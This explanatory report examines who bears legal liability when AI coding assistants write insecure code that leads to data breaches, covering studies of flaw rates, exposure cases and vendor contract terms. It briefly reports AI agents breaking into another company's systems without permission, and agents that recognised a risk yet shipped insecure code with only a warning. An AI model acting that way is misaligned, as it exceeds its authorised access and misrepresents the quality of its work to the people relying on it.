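# Who bears liability when AI-generated software causes a security breach

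## Who could be asked to pay when AI-written code leads to a breach?

A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes or changes software on request. Some suggest a line at a time, while others build a whole application from a description in plain English. People who have never programmed now use these tools to release software to customers. Some of that software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do things they shouldn't be able to do, such as read other people's records. When an attacker exploits one, several companies have contributed to the code, and courts have to divide the loss under rules that mostly predate their products.

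This example and its figures are invented. A five-person firm builds a booking app for medical clinics with a coding assistant that costs $200 a month. Nobody at the firm reads much of the code. Patients sign in, pick a time and fill in a form about their symptoms. The records are stored in a hosted database, where a short rule controls which rows each user can read. The rule should let patients read only the rows with their own ID, but the assistant wrote one that lets any signed-in user read every row. The app looks fine in use because its screens load only the patient's own row. Then someone signs up as a patient, queries the database directly and downloads the whole table of 50,000 records. The total loss is $2 million, or $40 a record.

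Real assistants make this kind of mistake. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Claroc asked Grok, the assistant from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), for a customer list for a four-person sales team. Grok added sign-in buttons unprompted, but its code made everyone who signed in a member of the team before checking whether they belonged to it. The check therefore always passed, and an uninvited account could view every customer, edit one record and delete another. The data in that test was made up, but The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that an education app on the app-building platform Lovable exposed 18,697 real user records. Its sign-in logic admitted anonymous visitors and blocked legitimate users.

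### Who had a hand in the flaw

The thief is the obvious person to pay, but victims seldom find the thief, and a thief they do find seldom has $2 million. The practical question is therefore who else they could ask to pay.

The first candidate is the model developer, the company that trained the underlying model. It knew nothing about this app, but it knew, or could easily have learned, that models write insecure code at some rate, and it controls the training that sets that rate. *Broken by Default* (2026) suggests there was room for improvement. In its experiments, models reviewed code they had written that contained flaws a mathematical solver had proved exploitable, and they caught 70 of 89. Yet adding explicit security instructions to the original request lowered the average flaw rate by only four percentage points. Newer models may do better on both counts, but the gap suggests that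 customers gain little by asking for secure code, and that a change in training or an automatic review step might reduce flaws much more.

The vendor is the company that sells the coding assistant. It may have trained the model itself or may rent it from a model developer. Either way, the vendor controls the hidden instructions, the security scan and the settings on the publishing screen. In the invented case, its servers also received the request for a clinic booking app, so the vendor could have inferred that the app would handle health records. Vendors choose different settings. The Hacker News reports that when Claroc's researchers published apps from Grok, "Anyone with the link" was already selected, while ChatGPT's app builder started at "Only me". The second is a secure default, a setting that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it.

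Two vendors of AI app-building tools, Replit and Lovable, have pointed to the customer's role in securing an app. The security firm Red Access found about 5,000 exposed apps and files with sensitive corporate data, including a hospital's app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users decide whether an app is public and can change the setting with a click. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's register of software flaws, records that weak access rules let outsiders read or write the databases of sites built with Lovable. It also records that Lovable disputes the finding because each customer "accepts a responsibility" for protecting the app's data.

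This answer works fairly well when the problem is a public/private switch that the customer could see, but less well for the clinic app. The firm never chose to let patients read one another's records, and no setting on screen would have shown that they could. A security scan might have missed the flaw too. Semafor reported in 2025 that Lovable's new scan checked only whether access controls were on, and the clinic app's controls were on but incorrect.

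The database platform stored the records and enforced the bad rule exactly as written. Such a company can detect when a table has no row-by-row access rules. Supabase, a platform that many AI-built apps use, emails project owners about these tables, but in its review of the previous year's security work, Supabase (2026) also writes that "Application-level security remains the responsibility of each customer." It later announced in April that new tables would stay out of reach of its automatic data interface until a developer grants access, because AI tools now create tables with no human reviewing the change (Supabase, 2026). The new default would not have protected the clinics, because their app cannot work unless signed-in patients can reach the table. The assistant would have granted that access anyway, and the change leaves the rules for individual rows as they were.

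The next candidate is the deployer, the company or person that puts the software into use and holds the data. Here that is the five-person firm. It knew that the records were medical and that nobody had checked the code. It could have created two test patients and tried to open one's record from the other's account, which takes minutes, or paid a professional to attack the app before launch. Skipping such checks is close to the definition of vibe coding, or building software by prompting alone, which Lawfare describes as accepting AI-generated code without thorough review or manual testing. It is debatable whether people like these can be expected to know better. Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, told Axios that he doubts it is feasible to teach the whole world about security, and gave his own mother, who uses Lovable, as an example.

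The clinics picked the app and sent their patients to it. They could not see the code, but they could have asked for a test report or proof of insurance. The patients typed in their symptoms because the clinics told them to, and could not have changed anything. The insurers of the firm and the clinics knew what was on the application forms. They could have asked who wrote the software and refused cover until somebody tested it.

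### What the $2 million consists of

McDonald Hopkins' *Vibe coding, Real liability*, a US law firm's note to businesses, lists what can follow such a breach: duties to notify the people affected, investigations by regulators, class actions, contract claims from customers, trouble with the insurer and a damaged reputation. An invented breakdown for the clinic app might look like this.

| Kind of loss | Amount | Who feels it first |
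|---|---|---|
| Investigation and notification: forensic experts, lawyers, letters to 50,000 people | $600,000 | The firm |
| Lost business: clinics that cancel, sales that fall through | $300,000 | The firm |
| Fines | $200,000 | The firm |
| Customers' claims: the clinics' own staff time, legal costs and lost patients | $500,000 | The clinics, until the firm repays them |
| Harm to patients: fraud, hours on the phone, distress | $400,000 | The patients |

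The firm bears the $1.1 million in the top three rows without anyone suing it. The other $900,000 falls on the clinics and patients, who must claim it to recover it. The clinics probably will, since each has a contract and a sizeable bill. The patients' harm averages $8 each, too little to justify individual lawsuits, so they can recover it only if a lawyer gathers them into a class action (one suit on behalf of many people). The harm also varies widely. Most patients may never notice anything, but a few find that a stranger knows about their psychiatric treatment, and money does not repair that very well.

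### How a loss moves from one party to another

Each contract can shift losses from one party to the other. A warranty is a seller's promise about the quality of what it sells. If the firm promised the clinics that patients could see only their own records, the clinics can claim against the firm for breaking that promise. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs from certain claims, and a careful clinic would have obtained one from the firm to cover suits by patients.

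The firm would want both from the vendor, but vendors' standard terms tend to include a warranty disclaimer, by which the seller promises nothing about quality, and a liability cap, which limits what the customer can recover, often to the fees paid. A cap at twelve months' fees would let the firm recover only $2,400 of its $2 million loss. The clinics and patients have no contract with the vendor. If the vendor rents its model, the firm may have no contract with the model developer.

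Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require a contract. A patient would argue that any reasonable firm, before going live with medical records, tests whether one patient can open another's file. The firm would need to show evidence of the care it took. Justine Phillips, a cybersecurity lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026), expects lawsuits to push companies to document how they used AI to write software so that they have such evidence. The firm could also accuse the vendor of negligence for selling a tool that writes, without a warning, rules that let one patient open another's file. That case is harder to make in the United States because nearly all the firm's losses are financial, and the economic loss rule usually leaves purely financial losses to contract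 law.

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however careful the maker was. The product could be the app or the AI assistant that wrote its code. The app has an obvious defect, but whether an online service counts as a "product" is open to dispute. A claim against the assistant's maker is harder, because the assistant might write the correct rule nine times in ten, and the claimant would have to explain what makes it defective and not just fallible.

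Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) raises a broader worry, that product liability assumes a manufacturer who designed, tested and understood the product, while no human understands vibe-coded software in that way. As a description of the five-person firm this is about right. As a reason to expect the doctrine to break down it seems weak, since a rule that disregards the maker's care should have little trouble disregarding the maker's ignorance. (American courts do often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which lets some of the problem back in.)

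A regulatory fine is a public authority's penalty for breaking a rule, in this case one about protecting health data. The money goes to the state, not the patients. Fines are hard to pass on to someone else because some jurisdictions do not allow insurance against them.

A cyber insurance policy might pay for the firm's investigators, notification letters and defense in court. But McDonald Hopkins warns businesses against assuming that a policy will automatically cover an app built by an AI tool, since weak security around the app can become an issue when the business makes a claim. An insurer that does pay normally gains a right of subrogation, which lets it sue whoever caused the loss. The vendor might then face a large insurer's lawyers instead of a five-person firm. But the insurer generally takes over the firm's claim as it stands, so if the firm signed a contract that caps recovery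 at $2,400, the insurer can't recover more than that either.

### Two different kinds of AI break-in

News coverage tends to mix breaches like the clinic's with two other problems. One is attackers using AI as a tool. Red Access, for instance, found fake sites built with Lovable that imitated Bank of America and FedEx to trick people into giving up personal information. The code on those sites did what the attackers wanted, and the fraud didn't require a flaw in the banks' or shippers' own software. The clinic thief may well have used a chatbot to write the script that copied the records, but that would change little about who pays, because the table was open to anyone who requested it.

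AI agents can also break into systems themselves. In September 2026 the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI because its agents had got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants a California court to forbid the practices that led to the intrusion. The dispute is about a developer's responsibility for what its own agents did. In the clinic case, the assistant only wrote a bad rule, which a customer put into service and a person later exploited, so the vendor can try to shift blame to the customer and the attacker in a way that OpenAI cannot.

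### The short answer today

No US federal court had ruled on a breach of vibe-coded software by late May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, so any answer rests on general rules and on how lawyers expect courts to apply them. Lawyers on both sides of such suits mostly agree that the company entrusted with the data can be held responsible. Matthew Wilson, whose firm represents plaintiffs, told Bloomberg Law that what matters is whether a company was entrusted with private information and whether that information got out, and that it makes little difference whether a human or a machine made the error. McDonald Hopkins, which advises businesses, tells them that an organization stays responsible for the personal data it collects and that "the AI wrote it" is unlikely to be a meaningful defense. Lotz notes that a 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI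 acted on its own.

The deployer usually pays first, and the dispute is over how much it can recover from its insurer, the vendor or anyone further up the supply chain. The clinic firm has five employees and probably far less than $2 million. The clinics and patients will bear any losses the firm can't pay or recover from others.

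## How often is AI-written code insecure, and has it caused breaches?

The clinic app is invented, so its relevance depends on how often real coding assistants write vulnerable code and how often someone then uses the vulnerability to take data. Many studies have measured how often the code is vulnerable, with results from under 2% to over 90%, but almost nobody has measured how often the vulnerabilities are used to take data. The results vary mostly because some studies counted short test tasks, while others counted single changes to a program or whole applications, so a figure means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

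### Laboratory tests

The best-known early figure comes from a 2022 paper in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot prompts built around known types of weakness. About 40% of the completions were vulnerable, according to the summary in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). At the time, Copilot mostly completed code as a programmer typed. The 40% rate applies to situations in which mistakes are easy to make, not to everything Copilot wrote.

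In a 2023 Stanford user study, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure, according to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026). This misplaced confidence may matter more for liability than the flaws do, because a firm that trusts its code is unlikely to pay for a penetration test before launch.

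For current models, the longest series of tests comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. Each model gets five programming tasks for every combination of four languages and four types of flaw, which makes 80 tasks. The prompts don't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner decides whether the answer is safe. In the first round, in July 2025, 45% of the answers contained a flaw. A year later, in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the figure was 44%, although nearly 100% of the code compiled. (Compiling is a low bar, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, but models were clearing it almost every time while failing the security test almost half the time.)

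In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode called the increase the first meaningful gain since the series began.

The gain is probably real but smaller than it looks. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from adding newer, stronger models. The top score has barely changed in a year. The October release lists the previous high as 68%, the best score in July, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in an earlier round. If the benchmark still has 80 tasks, each is worth 1.25 points, and the new high beats that 72% by less than one task's worth.

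The breakdowns don't match the headline either. The blogger Jeroen Vonk calculated in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026) that the October scores for the four flaw types average 50.4%, not 62%. For July, Veracode gave averages of 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones, and no mixture of those can produce 56%. The headline and the breakdowns must cover different models or weigh them differently. One guess is that the breakdowns include many of the older models Veracode has tracked.

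Scores varied widely by type of flaw. Models passed 87% of the October tasks on weak cryptography and 84% of those on SQL injection, in which a user's input ends up running as a database command. They passed only 18% on cross-site scripting, in which a stranger's text runs as code in someone else's browser, and 13% on log injection, in which a user's text can forge entries in a log file. According to Vonk, cross-site scripting usually has a standard fix that a model can pick up from recent code, and its score rose by three points. Log injection has no such function to call, because the programmer has to follow the user's input through the whole application, and its score has stayed around 12% in every round. If the breakdowns do include old models, that flat score is weaker evidence about the newest ones than it seems.

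Two limits matter more for liability. Veracode tests models without the scans and reviews that a vendor can add. Its four flaw types also don't include bad access rules, the kind of flaw that exposed the clinic's patients.

### Whole applications

Deng and colleagues studied apps that people had put online. They searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, and kept those in which AI had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the saved changes. That left 9,041 applications. Of the web apps among them, 984 were live, and the team picked 200 of these at random.

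Four combinations of AI agents and auditing instructions examined each of the 200 apps and produced 11,150 raw reports. The team merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI hadn't introduced. An AI agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each remaining flaw and tried harmless probes against the live site. Two authors with security expertise reviewed every surviving case, and both had to agree that it was exploitable, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the median among those was six. The team rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical.

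The most common flaw was broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete checks on who may see or do something. It made up 29% of the flaws and affected 64% of the apps. One affected app was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large volume of customer information. So the invented clinic app is fairly typical, at least among small open-source projects.

The authors also read the code and its history to work out how each flaw arose.

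| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant left out a safeguard that the request didn't mention | 658 | 55.5% |
| The design was good enough for a demo but insecure | 174 | 14.7% |
| The assistant protected one part of the app and missed others | 110 | 9.3% |
| A fix for some visible error weakened a safeguard | 100 | 8.4% |
| The app relied on a security step by the user, who didn't take it | 72 | 6.1% |
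| Temporary code went live unfinished | 50 | 4.2% |
| The code relied on a function or fact that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| The project's instructions asked for something insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

One app in the "unfinished" group had a login page that never checked the password, so anyone who typed a registered email address could get in. The code contained a comment with a reminder to add the check later.

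Only two rows of the table, covering about 7% of the flaws, can be attributed directly to the user. The true share is likely higher, because an insecure instruction could be detected only if it survived in the project's files or comments, and most people type their requests into a chat window. But lawyers will fight mainly over the row that is by far the largest. A vendor can argue that the customer never asked for the safeguard, and the customer can answer that any competent developer would store passwords safely without being asked.

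Asking the agent for production-ready or secure code does seem to help, though. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to the point before the flaw appeared, and had an agent repeat the job under eight conditions, three times each. With a short prompt and a mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut this to 11.0%, and building security instructions into the agent cut it to 11.9%. A stronger model made no difference (26.2%), but a weaker one was clearly worse (39.5%). The worst result, 45.7%, came from long prompts full of technical detail, apparently because the agent followed them too literally.

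*Broken by Default* found a gain of only four points from explicit security instructions, so the effect of asking for secure code must depend a lot on the task and the model. Adding a few words about production is about as easy as a precaution gets, and a vendor could do it for every request without the customer knowing.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent recognized the risk but produced the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or comment instead of fixing the flaw. A vendor could present such a warning as proof that it told the customer about the risk. That argument would probably be stronger if the warning appeared on the screen than if it was in a file the customer never opened.

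### Changes to established software

The lowest figures come from software with more experienced people involved. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits (saved batches of changes) marked as made with one of five AI assistants. All came from public projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, a rough sign of popularity. The team ran automatic scanners on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

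They found 484,366 issues, mostly untidy code. Security issues made up 22,687 of them, or 4.7%. These appeared in only 5,142 commits, 1.7% of the total, but in 26% of the projects. The AI commits also fixed some older security issues, but introduced about 1.5 for each one they fixed.

The 1.7% figure is for commits and the 91% figure is for apps, so the gap between them doesn't show that professionals have solved the problem. A commit may change only a few lines, while an app contains everything its maker ever added. The scanners also look for risky patterns rather than flaws shown to be exploitable. They would flag some code that is harmless as it stands, and could easily miss a well-formed access rule that lets in the wrong people. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the issues by hand and found that 86% were genuine.

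Reviewers catch some of the flaws, but not always quickly. In one of Microsoft's own projects, Copilot wrote a database query that inserted a user-supplied name directly into the command, a classic SQL injection vulnerability. The query stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

### Published vulnerabilities

A third approach is to take reported vulnerabilities and check whether AI tools introduced them. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 published vulnerabilities that the lab traced to AI tools between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, of which 43 were high or critical in severity. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

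The lab's software collects public security advisories and looks for the change that fixed each flaw. It then uses git blame, a tool that shows which commit last altered each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. If a co-author line, a bot's email address or another signature links that commit to one of 40 AI tools, a language model checks whether the change really caused the vulnerability. According to Vibe Security Radar, git blame can pick the wrong commit, and the small language model may misjudge borderline cases.

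The lab's 78 cases are under 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. That low share isn't reassuring, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix to trace, and many AI tools leave no signature. When the count stood at 74, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that it was a lower bound and that the other cases were not necessarily human-written. He estimated the true number at five to ten times the count, which would be several hundred.

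The trend is also hard to interpret. Assistants may have been writing worse code, but it could equally be that more people were using them, or using the ones that label the code they write. The method also detects only flaws in public code that have a public fix, so it would miss one in a private booking app.

### Is AI-written code worse than human code?

None of these counts shows whether AI-written code is less secure than human-written code, because none has a human comparison group. Veracode didn't give its 80 tasks to human programmers. Deng and colleagues excluded flaws that people had introduced, and Liu and colleagues looked only at commits with an AI signature. Human programmers also write code vulnerable to SQL injection, and did so long before coding assistants existed.

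The Stanford study compared people with and without an assistant and found that the assistant made their code less secure. But the assistants of 2023 are a poor guide to those of late 2026. Deng and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, partly because a developer may notice the assistant's mistakes and correct them before release.

The paper also reports broken access control in 64% of its vibe-coded sample, compared with 3.74% of the applications in data from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks the most common risks in web applications. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly because their scope and methods differ so much. The study used four AI audits and two expert reviewers per app, which would presumably find many flaws in human-written software as well.

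"The same task" is also hard to define here, because many people who build apps by prompting could not have built them by hand. The alternative to the clinic app might have been a paper form or a booking product from an established company. Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. Even if an assistant's code is as secure as a junior developer's, that many apps built by people who can't check them will expose more personal data. A court deciding whether a vendor took reasonable care may want the human comparison, but it probably won't matter to patients whose records are on the internet.

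### Exposed data and stolen data

The fullest public account of an exposure is about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it, according to Red Sky Alliance's *What is Moltbook & Why Did it Attract Our Attention?*. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary users and within minutes found a key to its Supabase database in the code the site sends to every visitor's browser.

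Neowin explains that a key of that kind is normally safe to publish, as long as the database has row-by-row rules about who can read what. Moltbook's had none, so anyone with the key could read and change everything. According to Fortune (2026), the exposed data included thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the API keys (secret codes that let software act for an account) of 1.5 million agents. Outsiders could also edit posts and impersonate any agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* describes the review as simple and non-intrusive, and it's hard to see why Schlicht couldn't have run one first.

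The AI assistant, Supabase and Schlicht share the fault. If Schlicht's account is accurate, the assistant probably set up the database without the access rules. Supabase allowed outsiders to reach tables that lacked those rules, and Schlicht launched the site without a check that took outsiders minutes. Supabase later made tables closed by default, which might have helped unless the assistant had opened them to make the site work.

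Wiz read some of the data. According to Particle News, Wiz helped Moltbook fix the flaw within hours and later deleted what it had accessed. There seems to be no public report of anyone else taking the data, but the key was so easy to find that the lack of a report is weak evidence that no one did.

The Lovable flaw, CVE-2025-48757, is the most similar to the clinic's, except that visitors could read other people's data without signing in. Deng and colleagues note its severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The weak access rules were in the generated apps and appeared across many sites, so they are hard to blame on one careless customer, although Lovable holds its customers responsible. A CVE entry describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, so it doesn't establish whether anyone has exploited it.

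Judging by Replit's reply, the problem with the apps that Red Access found was often a public/private setting rather than the code. In those cases, the fault lies with the user if the app started out private and the user made it public, and mostly with the platform if it started out public and nobody noticed. Red Access counted apps and files that strangers could open, so its figures don't show how many files strangers took.

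None of the three cases includes a confirmed theft by a criminal. Proving that a criminal stole data from an exposed database takes access logs, a copy of the data for sale, or victims whose losses can be traced to it, and a five-person firm may not keep logs at all. The lack of known thefts therefore doesn't show that thefts are rare. AI-written flaws have probably led to some, given how many databases are exposed and how little skill it takes to find them, but these cases don't confirm any. Several of the losses in the clinic example, such as fraud against patients, arise only if somebody takes the records, so whether a theft occurred also affects how much money is at stake.

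### Who wrote the flaw?

If a thief takes the clinic's records and the firm wants the vendor to pay, the firm has to show that the assistant wrote the bad rule. That is simple if an assistant built the whole app in one session and nobody changed it afterward, but most software isn't built that way. Liu and colleagues point out that people and AI tools often work on the same files in turn, and that a project's history doesn't always record when somebody used AI. For example, a programmer can accept a suggestion, change two words and save it under their own name.

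The traces of AI that researchers rely on are also easy to lose. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but Zhao told The Register that most of the AI traces are gone and that his lab could confirm only about 20 cases. A company has a reason to remove the traces if it expects to be sued for using AI carelessly, and a reason to keep them if it hopes to sue its vendor.

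Even a perfect record of who wrote each line wouldn't always show who caused a flaw, because the most common flaw is missing code and git blame only works on lines that exist. In one of the apps that Deng and colleagues audited, the assistant added a check for an access key to a new part of the program but left 11 older functions without it. If a person had written those functions years earlier for a private network where they needed no check, and the assistant later connected them to the internet, git blame would attribute the insecure lines to the person even though the assistant's change made them dangerous. A court could reasonably blame the person, the assistant, or the manager who approved the change.

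Running the request again won't settle the matter. In the replay experiment, the same model, given the same prompt and starting code, wrote a safe version on some runs and an unsafe version on others in 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition. The vendor can therefore honestly present a safe run while the firm presents an unsafe one. Vendors also update their models, so the version that wrote the rule may no longer be available by the time of a trial.

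The patients' claim against the firm hardly depends on who wrote the rule, because the firm held their data either way. But the firm's claim against the vendor depends on it almost entirely, as would an insurer's if it paid the firm and then sued in its place. US civil courts require proof only that something is more likely than not, a lower standard than the explicit signature Georgia Tech requires. A saved conversation in which the customer asks for a booking app and the assistant replies with the faulty rule could therefore be enough. If the firm didn't keep that conversation, the only copy may be on the vendor's servers.

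## What do the coding tools' contracts say about insecure code?

Even if the clinic firm kept the conversation and can prove that the assistant wrote the bad rule, the contract it accepted when it signed up is the next obstacle.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of coding assistants. Two researchers independently sorted the documents' clauses by subject: who owns the output, who is responsible for it, what the provider may do with the user's data, and whether the wording allows for automated use. The documents were broadly similar in giving users the rights to the output and making them responsible for whether it is correct and legal. The providers differed more on who pays when a third party sues.

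The study compares wording and doesn't examine how courts treat it. Some of the documents were also old, such as one from April 2023 for Amazon's CodeWhisperer. GitHub's Copilot terms no longer apply to subscriptions that began or renewed on or after March 5, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*. But the bargain is the same in the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Lovable and Anysphere. (Anysphere makes Cursor, which now goes by the name Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports.)

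### Sold "as is"

All four vendors sell their service "as is", meaning the customer accepts it with any faults. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* don't promise that output is accurate, complete or free of errors. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also explicitly disclaim any warranty of "security". The consumer terms can easily apply to a small firm, because they cover companies that use a Claude Pro subscription.

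Some vendors promise business customers that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* includes this warranty, and OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 and Lovable's *Product Terms* (2026) for large customers include similar ones. Such a warranty could help the clinic firm if the documentation described, say, a check that stops one user from reading another's rows. It wouldn't help if the documentation said only that the tool suggests code, because the tool did that.

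The vendors also make customers check the output. Anthropic's business customers must decide whether the output suits their purpose and whether a human should review it, and Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* use almost the same words. Under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), users are "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating what the AI produces. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that in June 2025 Anysphere added a list of AI's limitations and a warning that users bear all the risks.

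ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code* quotes GitHub's terms, which leave users with "all responsibility" for their code, including any AI suggestions in it. Such clauses are common in the software business, and the tracker lists them at 281 of 343 platforms.

### Why US law allows the disclaimers

The wording of the disclaimers comes largely from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose rules on the sale of goods apply in every US state except Louisiana. The Code adds promises to a sale even if the seller makes none. Goods from a regular dealer must be fit for their ordinary purpose, a promise lawyers call merchantability. If the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill, the goods must also be fit for that particular purpose. The clinic firm has a decent argument that this second promise applies,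 since it typed its purpose into the tool and relied on the result.

Section 2-316 lets the seller remove both promises. A written exclusion of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous. An exclusion of fitness must also be written and conspicuous, although "as is" normally removes both promises. The requirement to be conspicuous explains the blocks of capital letters in most of these contracts. Anthropic tells consumers that it uses them "to make sure that you see it". Treude doubts that the capitals help developers understand much.

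The Code may not apply at all. It covers goods, which it defines as movable things, while a coding assistant usually runs on someone else's computers. Courts have often treated a licensed copy of a program as a good, as a federal appeals court did in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991). They tend to be more hesitant when the customer only logs in to a service. A coding assistant is hard to classify because the customer logs in to a service but receives a file of code.

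Whether the assistant is a good or a service probably won't help the firm. If it is a good, the disclaimer meets the requirements of section 2-316. If it is a service, ordinary contract law supplies fewer promises about quality, often little more than a duty to work with reasonable care, and a contract can limit liability for breaching that duty too.

### $2,400 for a $2 million loss

Even if the firm finds a broken promise, the vendors exclude indirect losses, which are the knock-on effects of a failure, including lost profits. The firm would therefore recover little or none of its $300,000 in lost business. The vendor would argue that the clinics' claims and the cost of notifying patients are indirect too. The firm would reply that the notification cost is a direct result of leaking patient records.

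That argument hardly matters, because of the liability cap. Anthropic, Anysphere and OpenAI limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and Lovable sets the same limit in its standard terms. At $200 a month, the clinic firm's fees come to:

12 × $200 = $2,400

$2,400 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.12% of the loss

The cap comes to about five cents for each of the 50,000 records, against a loss of $40 per record, or $2 million in total. It counts only the last 12 months of fees, so subscribing for longer would not raise it.

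Individual plans can be worse for customers. Anthropic's consumer terms and Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cap liability at the greater of six months' fees and $100, so the firm would get at most $1,200 and a free user at most $100. Lovable might owe nothing, because it separately excludes liability for errors in AI output.

Anthropic's liability limits cover negligence and strict product liability claims as well as contract claims, and Lovable's are similar. Courts have enforced such caps against large losses. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company blamed faulty software for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. Washington's supreme court upheld a license that limited the company's recovery to what it had paid for the software.

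Even the $2,400 would be hard to collect. US customers of Anthropic must take disputes to individual arbitration in San Francisco, and Lovable and Anysphere also rule out class actions, so few lawyers would take the case. Anysphere's business customers have one year to bring a federal claim and two years to bring a state one. Each period starts at the event behind the dispute, which could arguably be the day the assistant wrote the rule, long before anyone noticed the problem. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI generally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, so a firm that cancels may lose the conversation it needs as evidence.

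### Who pays when a patient sues

An indemnity clause can make the customer cover the vendor's losses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026), which govern apps that people build and host with ChatGPT, require the user to cover OpenAI's costs from claims by the app's visitors. If the clinic firm had built its app there and a patient sued OpenAI, OpenAI could require the firm to cover its costs. Anthropic's consumer terms include a similar promise about any product users build with the service. Anthropic's business customers promise less, mainly to cover claims about their own inputs and prohibited uses.

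The clinic firm may also have broken the vendor's rules. OpenAI bars customers from using ChatGPT Sites to handle records protected by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and Lovable bars such records from its standard plans. The patients' forms are very likely protected by HIPAA. A firm that stores them on Lovable despite the ban does so at its own risk and must cover the resulting claims against Lovable. Anysphere also forbids customers to send it such data. A business that does so loses the cap on what it owes Anysphere, but Anysphere keeps the cap on what it owes the business.

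OpenAI also forbids sites that "pose a security vulnerability" to their visitors. So if ChatGPT writes the bad access rule and the firm publishes it, the firm, not OpenAI, breaches the contract.

Anthropic and Anysphere promise to defend business customers against third-party claims that output infringes intellectual property, which in practice mostly means copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar promise. GitHub offers this protection for Copilot if the customer has turned on a filter that detects copied code. None of these indemnities covers a breach caused by a security flaw in the output. Lovable's standard terms offer customers no indemnity.

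OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows customers to claim indirect losses if OpenAI fails to keep its security commitments. Those commitments cover OpenAI's own systems, not the code its models write, and the liability cap still applies.

| Contract | Most the clinic firm could recover | Does gross negligence lift the cap? | Outside claims the vendor covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | $2,400 | No stated exception | Intellectual property |
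| Anthropic, consumer | $1,200 | No stated exception | None |
| Anysphere, business | $2,400 | Yes | Intellectual property |
| Anysphere, individual | $1,200 | No stated exception | None |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | $2,400 | Yes | Intellectual property |
| Lovable, standard | $2,400, possibly nothing | No stated exception | None |

The copyright promises show that vendors will accept some of the risk in their output. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how Anthropic followed Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in offering one in late 2023. The promises are conditional. OpenAI, for example, won't pay if the customer disabled or ignored its safety features.

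A vendor could make a similar promise for security, covering breaches as long as the customer left the security scan on and didn't edit the access rules. That would be riskier for the vendor, because the cost of a breach also depends on what the customer does with the app and whose data it collects, while a copyright claim often stems from training data that the model developer chose.

### Where the terms can fail

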